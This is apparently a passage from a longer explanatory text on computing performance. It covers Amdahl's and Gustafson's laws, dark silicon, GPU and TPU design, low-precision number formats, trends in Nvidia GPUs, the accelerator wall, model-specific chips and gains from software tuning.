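The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the serial part of a program limits what parallel processors can add. Suppose that one processor finishes a job in one unit of time, and that a share p of this time goes on work that can be divided. With n processors the divisible part takes p/n, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

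S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 95% of the work is parallel, 64 processors give

S = 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/64) ≈ 15.4.

As n grows, p/n shrinks towards zero and the speedup S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 20 here. S can't exceed that with any number of processors, because the serial 5% still takes one twentieth of the original time. Going from 64 processors to 1,024 takes 16 times as much hardware and makes the job only 27% faster.

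Real programs usually speed up less than the formula predicts, because it leaves out the time processors spend exchanging data and waiting for locks. Both tend to grow with the number of processors.

### Gustafson's reply

Twenty years later, John Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran simulations of stressed beams, waves and fluid flow on a machine with 1,024 processors. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. Amdahl's law gives speedups of only about 110 to 200 for these programs, whose serial share was 0.4 to 0.8%.

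The explanation is that the simulations had grown with the machine. Scientists who get a bigger computer seldom run the old problem faster. They use a finer grid or more time steps, and let it run about as long as before. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant instead of the job. Let the parallel machine take one unit of time, of which a share p goes on parallel work. A single processor would need n times as long for that part, so the speedup is

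S = (1 − p) + p × n.

With p = 0.95 and n = 64, this is 0.05 + 60.8, or about 61.

| Processors | Speedup, job stays the same (Amdahl) | Speedup, job grows (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 9.1 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 15.4 | 60.9 |
| 1,024 | 19.6 | 972.9 |

*Both columns assume p = 0.95, but Amdahl measures that share on one processor and Gustafson on the parallel machine.*

The two laws are consistent. In Gustafson's 64-processor case, the serial work would take up only 0.08% of the time on a single processor, because the parallel work has grown so much. Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 61 for that share. Gustafson disputed the assumption that p stays fixed as machines grow.

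Gustafson's own assumption can fail too. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) points out that the serial part must not grow with the problem, or must grow slowly enough to ignore. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), published in the same month as Gustafson's article, distinguishes doing more work from solving a larger problem, because for many scientific methods the work grows faster than the size of the problem. Doubling the resolution of a three-dimensional simulation takes 16 times the work if it also requires twice as many time steps. At that rate, 64 times the work makes the resolution only 2.8 times finer.

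Amdahl's assumption suits a fixed job that someone wants finished sooner, such as opening a document or answering one question, while Gustafson's suits work that people expand as they get more computing power, such as weather forecasting. AI developers have mostly behaved as Gustafson described, using extra chips to train larger models on more data.

### Dark silicon

Even work that splits perfectly across cores needs power for every core. Since the end of Dennard scaling, chips have been able to hold more cores than they can run at full speed. In MIRI's *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), Esmaeilzadeh defines dark silicon as the fraction of a chip that has to stay off at all times because of power constraints. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) projected how large this fraction would become and how much speed further cores could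 add.

They combined three models. The first projected the clock speed, power and area of circuits from the 45-nanometre generation to an "8 nm" generation. Its optimistic version followed the industry's roadmap, in which clock speed rose 31% and power fell 35% per generation, while its conservative version used 6% and 23%. The second model described the best cores that designers could build, based on the speed, power and area of real Intel and AMD processors. The third placed these cores on a chip limited to 111 mm² and 125 watts, equal to four Intel cores from 2008, and calculated how fast they would run 12 parallel benchmark programs. It added cores until the chip ran out of area or power, or until more cores barely increased its speed.

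On the optimistic assumptions, 21% of the chip would have to be powered off at 22 nanometres, and more than half at 8 nanometres. After five generations, the programs would run 7.9 times as fast on average, or 3.7 times on the conservative assumptions. Doubling their speed each generation would have made them 32 times as fast.

Limited power was only part of the reason. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues assumed practically unlimited power for the 8-nanometre chip, eight of the 12 programs still gained no more than tenfold, because too little of their work was parallel. Some of the "dark" area in the projection was therefore dark because the programs had no use for it, a case that the definition in the interview doesn't cover.

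The projection has been more accurate about clock speeds than about the consequences for the industry. Starting from the 3.2 gigahertz cores of 2008, the optimistic version implied about 12 gigahertz by 2024 and the conservative one about 4.3 by 2018. The i9-14900K's 6 gigahertz is closer to the conservative figure, which the researchers thought more realistic. They also warned that chips might hit an economic wall within three to five years and that Moore's law might then end, but manufacturers have kept adding transistors in the 15 years since.

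They did so partly by abandoning the model's fixed budgets for area and power, as Nvidia did with the B200. Manufacturers can also run all the cores more slowly instead of switching some off. Switching power follows P = C V² f, so two cores at half the clock speed draw no more of it than one at full speed, and less if the voltage can also fall. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) disputed the need for dark cores within months of the original paper. The percentages are hard to check against real chips, because where there isn't enough power for more logic, designers can fill the area with cache, which uses less power, or with special circuits that run only occasionally.

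Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested a different kind of program, ray tracing, which draws an image by following rays of light. In their model, it ran on 4,864 small cores at 8 nanometres, with only 8% of the chip left dark. Neural networks turned out to have much more in common with ray tracing than with the 12 benchmark programs.

### How a GPU runs thousands of threads

An image has millions of pixels that a computer can calculate separately, so GPU designers gave up speed on each thread so that they could run very many. Nvidia's H100 has 132 processors, each with 128 units for FP32 arithmetic. Each processor can keep up to 2,048 threads in progress, or about 270,000 across the chip.

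Nvidia's GPUs handle threads in groups of 32, called warps. All the threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time on different data. One thread might multiply the first pair of numbers in a list while another multiplies the second. The processor reads and decodes the instruction once for all 32, which leaves more area and energy for arithmetic. This works badly for programs with many decisions. If half the threads in a warp need one branch and half need the other, the processor runs the branches one after the other, and half the threads are idle each time.

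Having many threads also hides the delay in reading from memory. For a core that completes one instruction per cycle when it isn't waiting, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues' model gives

share of time busy = T / (1 + r × t), up to a maximum of 1,

where T is the number of threads on the core, r the share of instructions that access memory and t the average wait in cycles. They set a trip to main memory at 426 cycles. If every fifth instruction makes that trip, a single thread keeps the core busy only 1.2% of the time. With 87 threads, one is nearly always ready to run while the others wait. Switching between them costs almost nothing, because each thread keeps its working data in its own storage on the chip. CPUs mainly shorten the wait instead, with large caches that hold data likely to be needed soon. Extra threads can't increase the bandwidth of the memory, though, so a GPU still runs into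 the memory wall.

Programs with less work that can be done in parallel gain much less from this design. In the model, an early Nvidia Tesla GPU ran the 12 benchmark programs 4 times as fast as a four-core CPU on average and 12 times as fast at best.

### Why neural networks fit

A neural network consists of layers, and most of the work in a layer is a matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies a table of inputs, A, by a table of parameters, B. The number in row i and column j of the result is

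c_ij = a_i1 b_1j + a_i2 b_2j + … + a_ik b_kj.

No entry in the result depends on any other, so the chip can calculate all of them at once. If 4,096 tokens pass through a layer with a table of 8,192 by 8,192 parameters, the result has 33.6 million entries, each a sum of 8,192 products. The chip can also split up each sum by adding the products in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on until one remains, which takes 13 rounds instead of 8,191 successive additions. Every thread follows the same instructions with hardly any branching, as warps require, and newer GPUs have dedicated circuits for the task, called tensor cores.

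Some calculations on long lists of numbers don't divide this easily. In a linear recurrence, each value is calculated from the one before it, so EvoBench, a collection of results for short test loops, classes recurrences as serial. It classes the matrix product as vectorisable, meaning that one instruction can process many numbers. Older language models were built around a recurrence and read text one word at a time. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, can process all the words of a text together during training because the whole text already exists.

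### What stays serial

A language model writes one token at a time. It needs token 100 before it can calculate token 101, and it has to run its layers in order for each token. A 10,000-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model on a B200 takes about 88 seconds at the 8.75 milliseconds per token calculated earlier. A second B200 with its own copy of the model can serve another user, but it doesn't shorten this answer.

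Splitting the model across chips helps up to a point. With an eighth of the parameters on each of eight chips, reading them takes about 1.1 milliseconds per token. But the chips must then exchange results at every layer, and this delay doesn't shrink with more chips. Developers can also use a small, fast model to predict the next several tokens, which the large model then checks in one parallel pass. The time saved depends on how many predictions are right. A company with spare chips can instead generate many answers to the same question at once, which helps if a person or program can pick out the good one.

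Training also consists of steps that must run one after another. In each step, the developer runs a batch of examples through the model, calculates how to adjust each parameter and makes the adjustments. The examples within a batch can run in parallel, but the steps can't, because each begins with the parameters that the last one produced. A run on 15 trillion tokens with 15 million tokens per batch takes a million steps, or 58 days at five seconds each. More chips can shorten each step or allow larger batches, but beyond some size, larger batches don't reduce the number of steps by much. If a step can't take less than one second, a million steps take at least 11.6 days on any number of chips.

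## What do specialised chips gain, and when does the gain run out?

A chip that runs thousands of threads is fast, but not necessarily efficient. If each instruction triggers only one small calculation, most of the energy goes on handling the instruction. Specialised chips do many multiplications per instruction and use shorter numbers. Since 2012, these changes have raised their speed on AI work far more than smaller transistors alone would have, but designers can make most such changes only once. The largest remaining savings come from moving less data, but may require chips that suit fewer tasks.

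### Where a general processor spends its energy

To add two numbers, a CPU fetches the instruction, decodes it, checks whether it can run before earlier instructions finish, finds the numbers and stores the result. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), reports in *Hardware for Deep Learning* that one instruction on an ARM processor used about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while adding two 16-bit integers takes 0.032. The addition therefore accounted for less than 0.1% of the energy.

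Fetching data can cost even more. The table gives Dally's figures for the 45-nanometre generation.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 32-bit integers | 3.1 |
| Multiply two FP16 numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two FP32 numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small SRAM (kilobytes) | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from a large SRAM (megabytes) | 50 |
| Read 32 bits from DRAM | 640 |

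One read from DRAM uses as much energy as 173 FP32 multiplications. A chip that fetched two new numbers from DRAM for every multiplication would use 99.7% of its energy on fetching. Designers therefore try to do as much arithmetic as possible with each instruction and each number fetched. Matrix multiplication suits both aims, because multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers uses every number n times.

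### Tensor cores and TPUs

A single matrix instruction makes the chip multiply two small tables of numbers. By Dally's figures, a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs, however much arithmetic follows.

| Instruction | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead (picojoules) | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiplication and addition | 1.5 | 30 | 95% |
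| Four multiplications, with the products added up | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| FP16 matrix multiplication | 110 | 30 | 21% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 | 30 | 16% |

Nvidia's tensor cores, introduced in 2017, are circuits for such instructions. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the first version multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices of FP16 numbers and added a third matrix to the result, doing all 64 multiply-adds in one clock cycle. Using the energies in the table, each multiply-add takes 2.2 picojoules instead of 31.5, about one-fourteenth as much. AMD added similar circuits to its GPUs in 2020 and Intel in 2022.

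According to *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019), Google built the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip designed around matrix multiplication, because it would otherwise have had to double its CPU datacentres just to meet demand for speech recognition. The paper puts the TPU's energy efficiency on neural networks at up to 80 times that of CPUs.

The core of the first TPU is a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Each multiplier holds one parameter of the model. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one place to the right in every clock cycle. Each multiplier multiplies the passing input by its parameter, adds the product to a running sum from above and passes the result to the multiplier below. The chip therefore reads each input once and uses it in 256 multiplications, and the running sums go to memory only at the bottom of the grid. The chip also has no circuits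 for reordering instructions or predicting branches, so it can do little besides run neural networks.

### Shorter numbers and skipped zeros

The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, because it combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, much as long multiplication does with digits. In Dally's figures, multiplying 32-bit integers takes about 15 times as much energy as multiplying 8-bit integers, and the circuit is 12 times as large. The saving for a whole chip is smaller, because memory traffic falls only in proportion to the number of bits. On Nvidia's GPUs, halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak speed.

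Shorter number formats have less precision and range. An FP4 number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent (the position of the point) and one for the fraction. It can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Neural networks still work with such coarse rounding partly because each result is the sum of thousands of products, whose errors tend to cancel. Developers also give each small group of numbers its own scale factor. For example, if the largest number in a group is 0.03, the chip stores it as 6 with a scale factor of 0.005, so the group uses the format's full range.

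Nvidia tested this with a chip that used one scale factor for each group of 16 to 64 numbers. It performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, compared with 9 trillion 8-bit operations for the H100. But the test chip measured only 0.153 mm², and it reached that efficiency at 0.46 volts with half of its inputs zero. A full accelerator also uses energy to move data across a large chip and to and from HBM.

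Sparsity also saves work. Many parameters in a trained network are close to zero, and a developer can often set them to exactly zero without making the model much worse. A chip can then skip multiplying by them, but skipping scattered zeros takes extra circuits and time. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have therefore supported a fixed pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The chip stores the other two with their positions, picks out the matching inputs and does half as many multiplications. This doubles the peak speed, but only for tables of numbers that fit the pattern.

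### Dally's thousandfold gain

Nvidia's K20X, released in 2012, peaked at 3.94 trillion operations per second in FP32. The H100 reaches 4,000 trillion in 8-bit formats with sparsity, about a thousand times as many. In 2023, Dally divided this gain among four causes. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion operations per second in FP4.

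| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | H100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| Complex instructions, such as matrix multiplication | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Chip area | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 4,800 | 4.8 |

*The last column follows by division.*

The share of the gain credited to each cause depends on the method. The Next Platform split the same thousandfold gain into factors of 4 for shorter numbers, 2.5 for process and clock speed, and 100 for architecture. Dally's factor of 16 for shorter numbers is the square of the fourfold cut in bits. That fits the way multipliers shrink, but it exceeds the fourfold speed-up that shorter formats normally give on a finished chip.

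A factor of 2.5 for the manufacturing process probably understates what smaller transistors contributed. The H100's 16,896 ordinary FP32 units reach about 67 trillion operations per second without matrix instructions, shorter numbers or sparsity, which is already 17 times the K20X's peak. That increase came from more units, higher clock speeds and about three times the power. Tensor cores working in FP16 raise the speed another 15-fold to 1,000 trillion, 8-bit numbers double it and sparsity doubles it again. By this count, specialisation provided a factor of about 60 and scaling up the old design provided a factor of about 17, though the specialised circuits also needed the extra transistors.

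Some of these sources can provide little further gain. Matrix instructions have already cut overhead to 16% of the energy in the best case, and removing the rest would improve efficiency by only a factor of 1.2. Number formats can halve only twice more, from four bits to two and then to one, for at most a fourfold gain if each halving gives the usual twofold gain. Sparsity could provide more if models worked with more zeros, or if chips also skipped zeros in the inputs, and Dally lists both as research directions. The manufacturing process keeps improving, but by Dally's count it contributed only a factor of 3 in 12 years. More chip area will keep adding speed, but also cost and power use. From the K20X to the B200, speed rose 5,000-fold and efficiency 1,250-fold, so power use rose about fourfold.

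Even so, Dally expected in 2024 that improvements in sparsity, number formats and data movement would together bring another tenfold gain. One of his proposals is to store the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. The largest rounding error of such a 4-bit format is 9%, against 13% for a comparable floating-point format and 33% for integers. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder because the chip has to convert them first, but the chip can postpone most of that work until the end of a long sum. The format would make four bits more useful, but there would still be few bits left to cut.

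### How few bits training tolerates

Training needs more precision than inference because it changes parameters in tiny steps. Suppose a parameter is 1.5 and the next adjustment is 0.001. The next FP4 value above 1.5 is 2, so ordinary rounding returns 1.5 every time and the parameter never changes. Developers avoid this by keeping a master copy of the parameters in a longer format and using short numbers only for the matrix multiplications. They can also round up or down at random, with the chance of rounding up proportional to the distance from the lower value. In the example, the chip would round up to 2 once in every 500 steps on average, which gives the right total over many steps.

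Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that they had used such methods to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in FP4. They kept some layers in longer formats, and the results were close to those of an 8-bit run. In the same year, Microsoft researchers built a 2-billion-parameter model whose parameters take only three values, but the numbers passing between its layers still had 8 bits. Four-bit training therefore looks workable at moderate scale, while the evidence for shorter formats covers only part of the calculation. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that converting numbers to short formats takes extra computation and that the methods often have to be adapted to particular data.

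### Eighteen years of Nvidia GPUs

A comparison of two chips depends heavily on which two are chosen. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead fitted growth curves to 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, and separately to the best GPU of each year. They included the speed of tensor cores once these were available, and used FP32 speed for GPUs from before 2016, which had no FP16 circuits.

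| Quantity | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time, all GPUs (years) | Doubling time, best GPU of each year (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| FP64 speed | 20–40% | 2.05–3.79 | 2.0 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 | 2.68 |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 | 3.39 |
| Power | 5% | 15 | 8.45 |

*Speeds exclude sparsity, which shortens the FP16 doubling time for all GPUs to 1.27 years.*

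FP16 speed per dollar rose by 41% a year across all the GPUs, doubling about every two years. Speed per watt rose faster, by 55% a year among the best GPUs. Buyers whose work is limited by memory bandwidth gained much less, because bandwidth per dollar rose by only 8% a year and took about nine years to double.

These are peak speeds at a clock rate that the chips can sustain only briefly. The prices are also less certain than the speeds, because Nvidia rarely publishes them and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar figures.

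"Huang's law" describes Nvidia's progress using figures from different number formats. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* credits the name to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. A 2024 version goes from the P100's 19 trillion operations per second in 2016 to the B200's 20,000 trillion, a growth rate of 138% a year based on only five GPUs. Shorter numbers account for a factor of 4 and sparsity for a factor of 2, which leaves a factor of about 130, or a doubling every 1.1 years. That is still faster than the long-run trend, partly because the P100 was Nvidia's last datacentre GPU before tensor cores, so their one-time gain is spread over only eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider extrapolating the law a bigger mistake, since that assumes number formats can keep getting shorter.

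They also doubt that their own, slower trends will continue. Many of the gains came from measures such as shorter number formats and putting two chips in one package, which they expect to bring diminishing returns.

### What a dollar of new chips buys

Some GPU models sell in the millions and others hardly at all, so growth rates for a catalogue of GPUs don't show what customers get for their money. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, weighted 24 chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon by their estimated sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the inflation-adjusted dollars spent on them.

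Epoch measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so the measure largely leaves out the gain from shorter formats. By this measure, price-performance rose by 49% a year (90% interval 36 to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

Price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 generation to Blackwell chips such as the B200. Three years of data with one such change are a weak basis for a trend. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar.

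The estimate also depends on which prices Epoch uses. For Nvidia's chips, it uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit margin. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so for those Epoch uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. That is one reason Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in the data. A company that rents TPUs from Google also pays a margin, so it wouldn't get the whole difference. Epoch also uses one representative price for most chips, counts chips sold instead of chips in operation, and leaves out the cost of the rest of the server.

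### The accelerator wall

If specialised chips improve mainly because they contain more and better transistors, they cannot replace transistor scaling for long. Fuchs and Wentzlaff tested this by separating the two kinds of progress. Using the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs, they modelled how much performance a chip's area, process, clock speed and power should provide. They then calculated the specialisation return:

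specialisation return = total gain / gain from the transistors.

Bitcoin mining is the clearest case, because it consists of repeating one fixed calculation. Miners moved from CPUs to GPUs, then to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and finally to chips made only for mining. The best of these were about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as an ordinary CPU. Nearly all the benefit of specialising came with the first dedicated chips. Among dedicated chips, performance rose 510-fold, but better transistors contributed a 307-fold gain, so the specialisation return (the gain not due to transistors) was only 1.7-fold.

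| Task and type of chip | Total gain in speed | Specialisation return | Further gain projected for "5 nm" chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, dedicated chips | 510× | 1.7× | 2–20× |
| Video decoding, dedicated chips | 64× | below 1× for the fastest | 3–130× |
| Drawing game images, GPUs | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× |
| Recognising images, FPGAs | 9–24× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× |

Fuchs and Wentzlaff use the term "accelerator wall" for the point where both kinds of progress stop. Once transistors no longer improve, designers can still rearrange a fixed number of them, but there are only so many good ways to do one calculation.

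The numerical limits are more out of date than the argument, because they are based on "5 nm" being the last process node. Manufacturers are now producing "2 nm" chips and plan further steps. The ranges are also wide, because the low figures are based on performance growing with the logarithm of the physical resources and the high figures on it growing in proportion to them.

Unlike Bitcoin miners, AI developers can change the calculation itself. Computer Architecture Today uses the term "computational confinement" for tasks like mining, whose fixed method leaves little to optimise. AI developers can retrain a model to work with 4-bit numbers or with half its parameters at zero, and adapting models and chips to each other in this way produced much of the factor of 60 in the H100. The neural networks that Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied also had the highest specialisation return. They expected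 that return to level off as the field matured, and the step from the H100 to the B200, which brought no new gain from instructions or sparsity, is consistent with that.

### Chips built around one model

Retraining models to suit chips can backfire if the models then change again. Fuchs and Wentzlaff note that frequent changes in algorithms can make specialised hardware obsolete, and a chip takes years to design and pay for, even if AI tools speed up the design. AI chips have mostly avoided this problem so far because they specialise in matrix multiplication rather than a particular model. Google was already using TPUs when researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and most of the transformer's computation was also matrix multiplication.

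Newer AI models may need a different balance of arithmetic and memory. Dally's 2024 talk included Hymba, an Nvidia model that combines the transformer's attention, which uses every earlier token, with layers that keep a fixed-size summary. It therefore needs less memory for long texts than a standard transformer. A programmable GPU can run both kinds of model, but a chip designed specifically for one might run the other badly or not at all.

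The developer Exstill is betting that the savings are worth this risk. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, begin with the least energy that a model's arithmetic needs. Their example is Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, writing after about 16,000 tokens of text. The number of multiply-adds for each new token is

N = P + 2 × layers × heads × head size × context length.

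The model needs about 1.72 billion multiply-adds per token for its parameters, one for each. Attention, which is split among 16 "heads" of size 128 in each of the model's 28 layers, adds 1.88 billion, for a total of 3.60 billion. A simulated 8-bit circuit of the "5 nm" class uses 0.246 picojoules per multiply-add, so the arithmetic for one token takes 0.89 millijoules.

Exstill then ran the model on an Nvidia B300. With one user, each token took 994 millijoules, or 1,120 times the energy of the arithmetic. With 16 users, that fell to 347 millijoules, or 391 times, but each user waited about three times as long per token.

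This gap arises because the GPU wastes energy while most of its arithmetic units wait, not because its tensor cores are inefficient. At its FP8 peak of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and its rated power of 1,100 watts, a B300 uses about 0.49 picojoules per multiply-add, only twice Exstill's figure. Exstill attributes the waiting to moving data from external memory and to layers of software and instruction handling, which add more than a millisecond to every token.

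A model this small is the worst case for the GPU. Reading 1.72 gigabytes of parameters at 8 terabytes per second takes about 0.2 milliseconds, a tenth of the 2.15 milliseconds that Exstill measured for one user. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, reading the parameters takes 8.75 milliseconds, so an extra millisecond would matter far less.

Exstill's proposed chip has the model's architecture built into its circuits and keeps all parameters and conversations on the chip. Customers could load new parameters, but not a model with a different architecture. In simulation, the unchanged Qwen model uses about 3 millijoules per token, 3.4 times the energy needed for its arithmetic alone, and the chip has room for one conversation. A model redesigned together with the chip uses 0.52 millijoules per token and leaves room for 12 users. The B300 used 690 times as much energy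 per token with 12 users.

Nobody has manufactured this chip, and the company selling the idea measured the competing B300 itself, using standard software. It estimates that careful tuning of the B300 would cut the advantage by about half. Memory capacity is a firmer limit, because SRAM cells covering the chip's entire 575 mm², at 0.021 square micrometres per bit, would hold only about 3.4 gigabytes and leave no space for arithmetic. If Exstill uses SRAM, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would need a hundred or more such chips. The company presents the design as a helper for large models, for example to draft tokens for them.

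### Tasks that specialised chips leave behind

Specialisation may also slow progress for everyone who still depends on CPUs, because buyers who switch to specialised chips stop funding better CPUs. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe how for decades better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for further improvements. Few customers had reason to switch, because when CPUs improved by 48% a year, a specialised chip that started out twice as fast lost its lead within two years. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, the lead lasts about nine years.

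A specialised chip also has high fixed costs, about $80 million with leading technology in 2018, which its buyers have to share. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a customer has to need before it pays to design a specialised one.

| CPU improvement per year | Chips needed if 100 times as fast | Chips needed if twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 83,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 8% | 15,000 | 81,000 |

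As CPU improvement slows, more customers pass these thresholds and switch to specialised chips. That leaves less money from CPU buyers to fund further improvement, which leads still more customers to switch. But some customers can't switch. Databases gain little from specialised circuits because their calculations are a poor fit, scientists with rare calculations need too few chips, and thousands of small users would struggle to organise a joint order.

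Thompson and Spanuth mention two ways around this. Cloud companies can pay for a specialised chip and rent it to many small customers. Users can also rewrite their algorithms for a chip that someone else has paid for, as AI researchers did with GPUs. Neither helps when a calculation is serial or unpredictable, because the Amdahl limit also applies to specialised parallel chips.

The financial half of the argument looks weaker now than in 2021. It assumed that factory costs would rise by 13% a year and the chip market by only 5%, so that at some point between 2026 and 2032 the market could support only one leading manufacturer. This was meant as a sign that the trends couldn't continue, not as a forecast. Since then, demand for AI chips has brought in much more money. Spending on them rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according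 to Epoch AI's data. A year of spending at that last quarter's rate would total about $240 billion, compared with $343 billion for the whole semiconductor industry in 2016. This money helps to pay for new process nodes that CPU designers can also use, although they have to compete with AI companies for factory capacity.

There is better evidence for fragmentation within GPUs. Scientists long benefited from GPUs that Nvidia sold for several purposes, but scientific simulations often need FP64 arithmetic, which AI doesn't. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP64 speed of Nvidia's best GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, presumably because Nvidia uses the transistors for shorter number formats. AMD's MI355X is 63 times as fast in FP64 as Nvidia's B300, released the same year, so scientists who can move their software to AMD's GPUs still have a supplier.

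## How much faster can ordinary software run on the same chips?

Programs that can't move to a specialised chip can still make better use of the one they have. Much software runs far slower than its processor allows, sometimes thousands of times slower, because programmers could rely on faster hardware instead of tuning their code. Tuning gives a one-time gain that ends near the processor's peak speed. Large AI systems already use carefully tuned routines, so they have less to gain, perhaps a two- to threefold speedup in training.

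### Why programmers let software get slow

The MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018) compares performance to a currency that programmers spend on things they value more, such as code that is easy to write, reuse and repair. For decades, new hardware kept increasing the performance available to them. An Apple II cost $1,395 in 1977 and ran at 1 megahertz, while a Power Macintosh G5 cost $1,499 in 2004 and ran at 1.8 gigahertz.

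People have long complained that programmers waste this speed. In 1995 the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth recalled in *A Plea for Lean Software* that a text editor had once needed as little as 8,000 bytes of storage. By then, new releases were adding megabytes, but Wirth saw no matching growth in what the software could do.

Reusing code is one cause of this bloat. MIT CSAIL gives the example of a programmer who needs to recognise a spoken yes or no and adapts a program that recognises a large vocabulary. If one such shortcut is 80% as efficient as purpose-built code, it wastes little. But if programmers stack 20 of them, the result is about 1/87 as efficient (0.8²⁰).

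Leiserson and colleagues argued in their 2020 paper that gains in computing performance must now come from better software, better algorithms and simpler hardware. They expect these gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", and to diminish as programmers use up the easy ones. Better algorithms, for example, are found at irregular intervals. The incentive to tune software is strongest for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run the same software on so many machines that even a small improvement saves a lot of money.

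### Multiplying two matrices 53,000 times faster

Leiserson and colleagues illustrate the possible speedup by multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers, which takes about 137 billion floating-point operations. The test machine had 18 processor cores and a peak speed of 836 billion FLOP/s, so a program running at that peak would take 0.16 seconds. A simple Python program took almost six hours. The table uses measurements from *Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk* (Schardl, 2024), slides by one of Leiserson's co-authors.

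| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total gain | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 6.5× | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation | 55 | 3.3× | 385 | 0.3% |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18× | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Divide and conquer | 1.30 | 2.3× | 16,197 | 12.6% |
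| Vectorisation by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Processor-specific instructions | 0.39 | 1.8× | 53,292 | 41.7% |

Python's interpreter reads, decodes and executes each statement in the program's innermost loop every time the loop runs, which is 69 billion times. A C compiler translates the program into machine instructions once, before it runs. Java starts by interpreting the program and compiles the parts that run most often.

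**Loop order.** The order of the program's three nested loops doesn't affect the result, but it does affect the speed, because the processor fetches memory in blocks of 64 bytes, enough for eight numbers. In the original order, the program moves down a column of the second matrix, where successive numbers are 4,096 places apart, so it uses only one number from each block. With the two inner loops swapped, it moves along rows and uses all eight. This cuts the miss rate in the last level of cache from 7.7% to 1.0%. Switching on the compiler's optimisations then triples the speed with no further change to the program.

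**Parallel loops.** Dividing the outermost loop among the 18 cores gives almost the full 18-fold gain. In Leiserson's lecture, this cut the running time to 3.18 seconds, but dividing the innermost loop instead raised it to 532 seconds, about ten times as long as on a single core. Dividing the innermost loop made the pieces of work so small that the cores spent most of their time on coordination.

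The cores still spend much of their time waiting for memory. Calculating one row of the result, which has 4,096 entries, takes 16.8 million memory accesses. Calculating a 64-by-64 square, which also has 4,096 entries, takes only 528,000 because the program uses each number it reads for many entries. A divide-and-conquer version of the program therefore repeatedly splits each matrix into quarters until the pieces fit into the cache.

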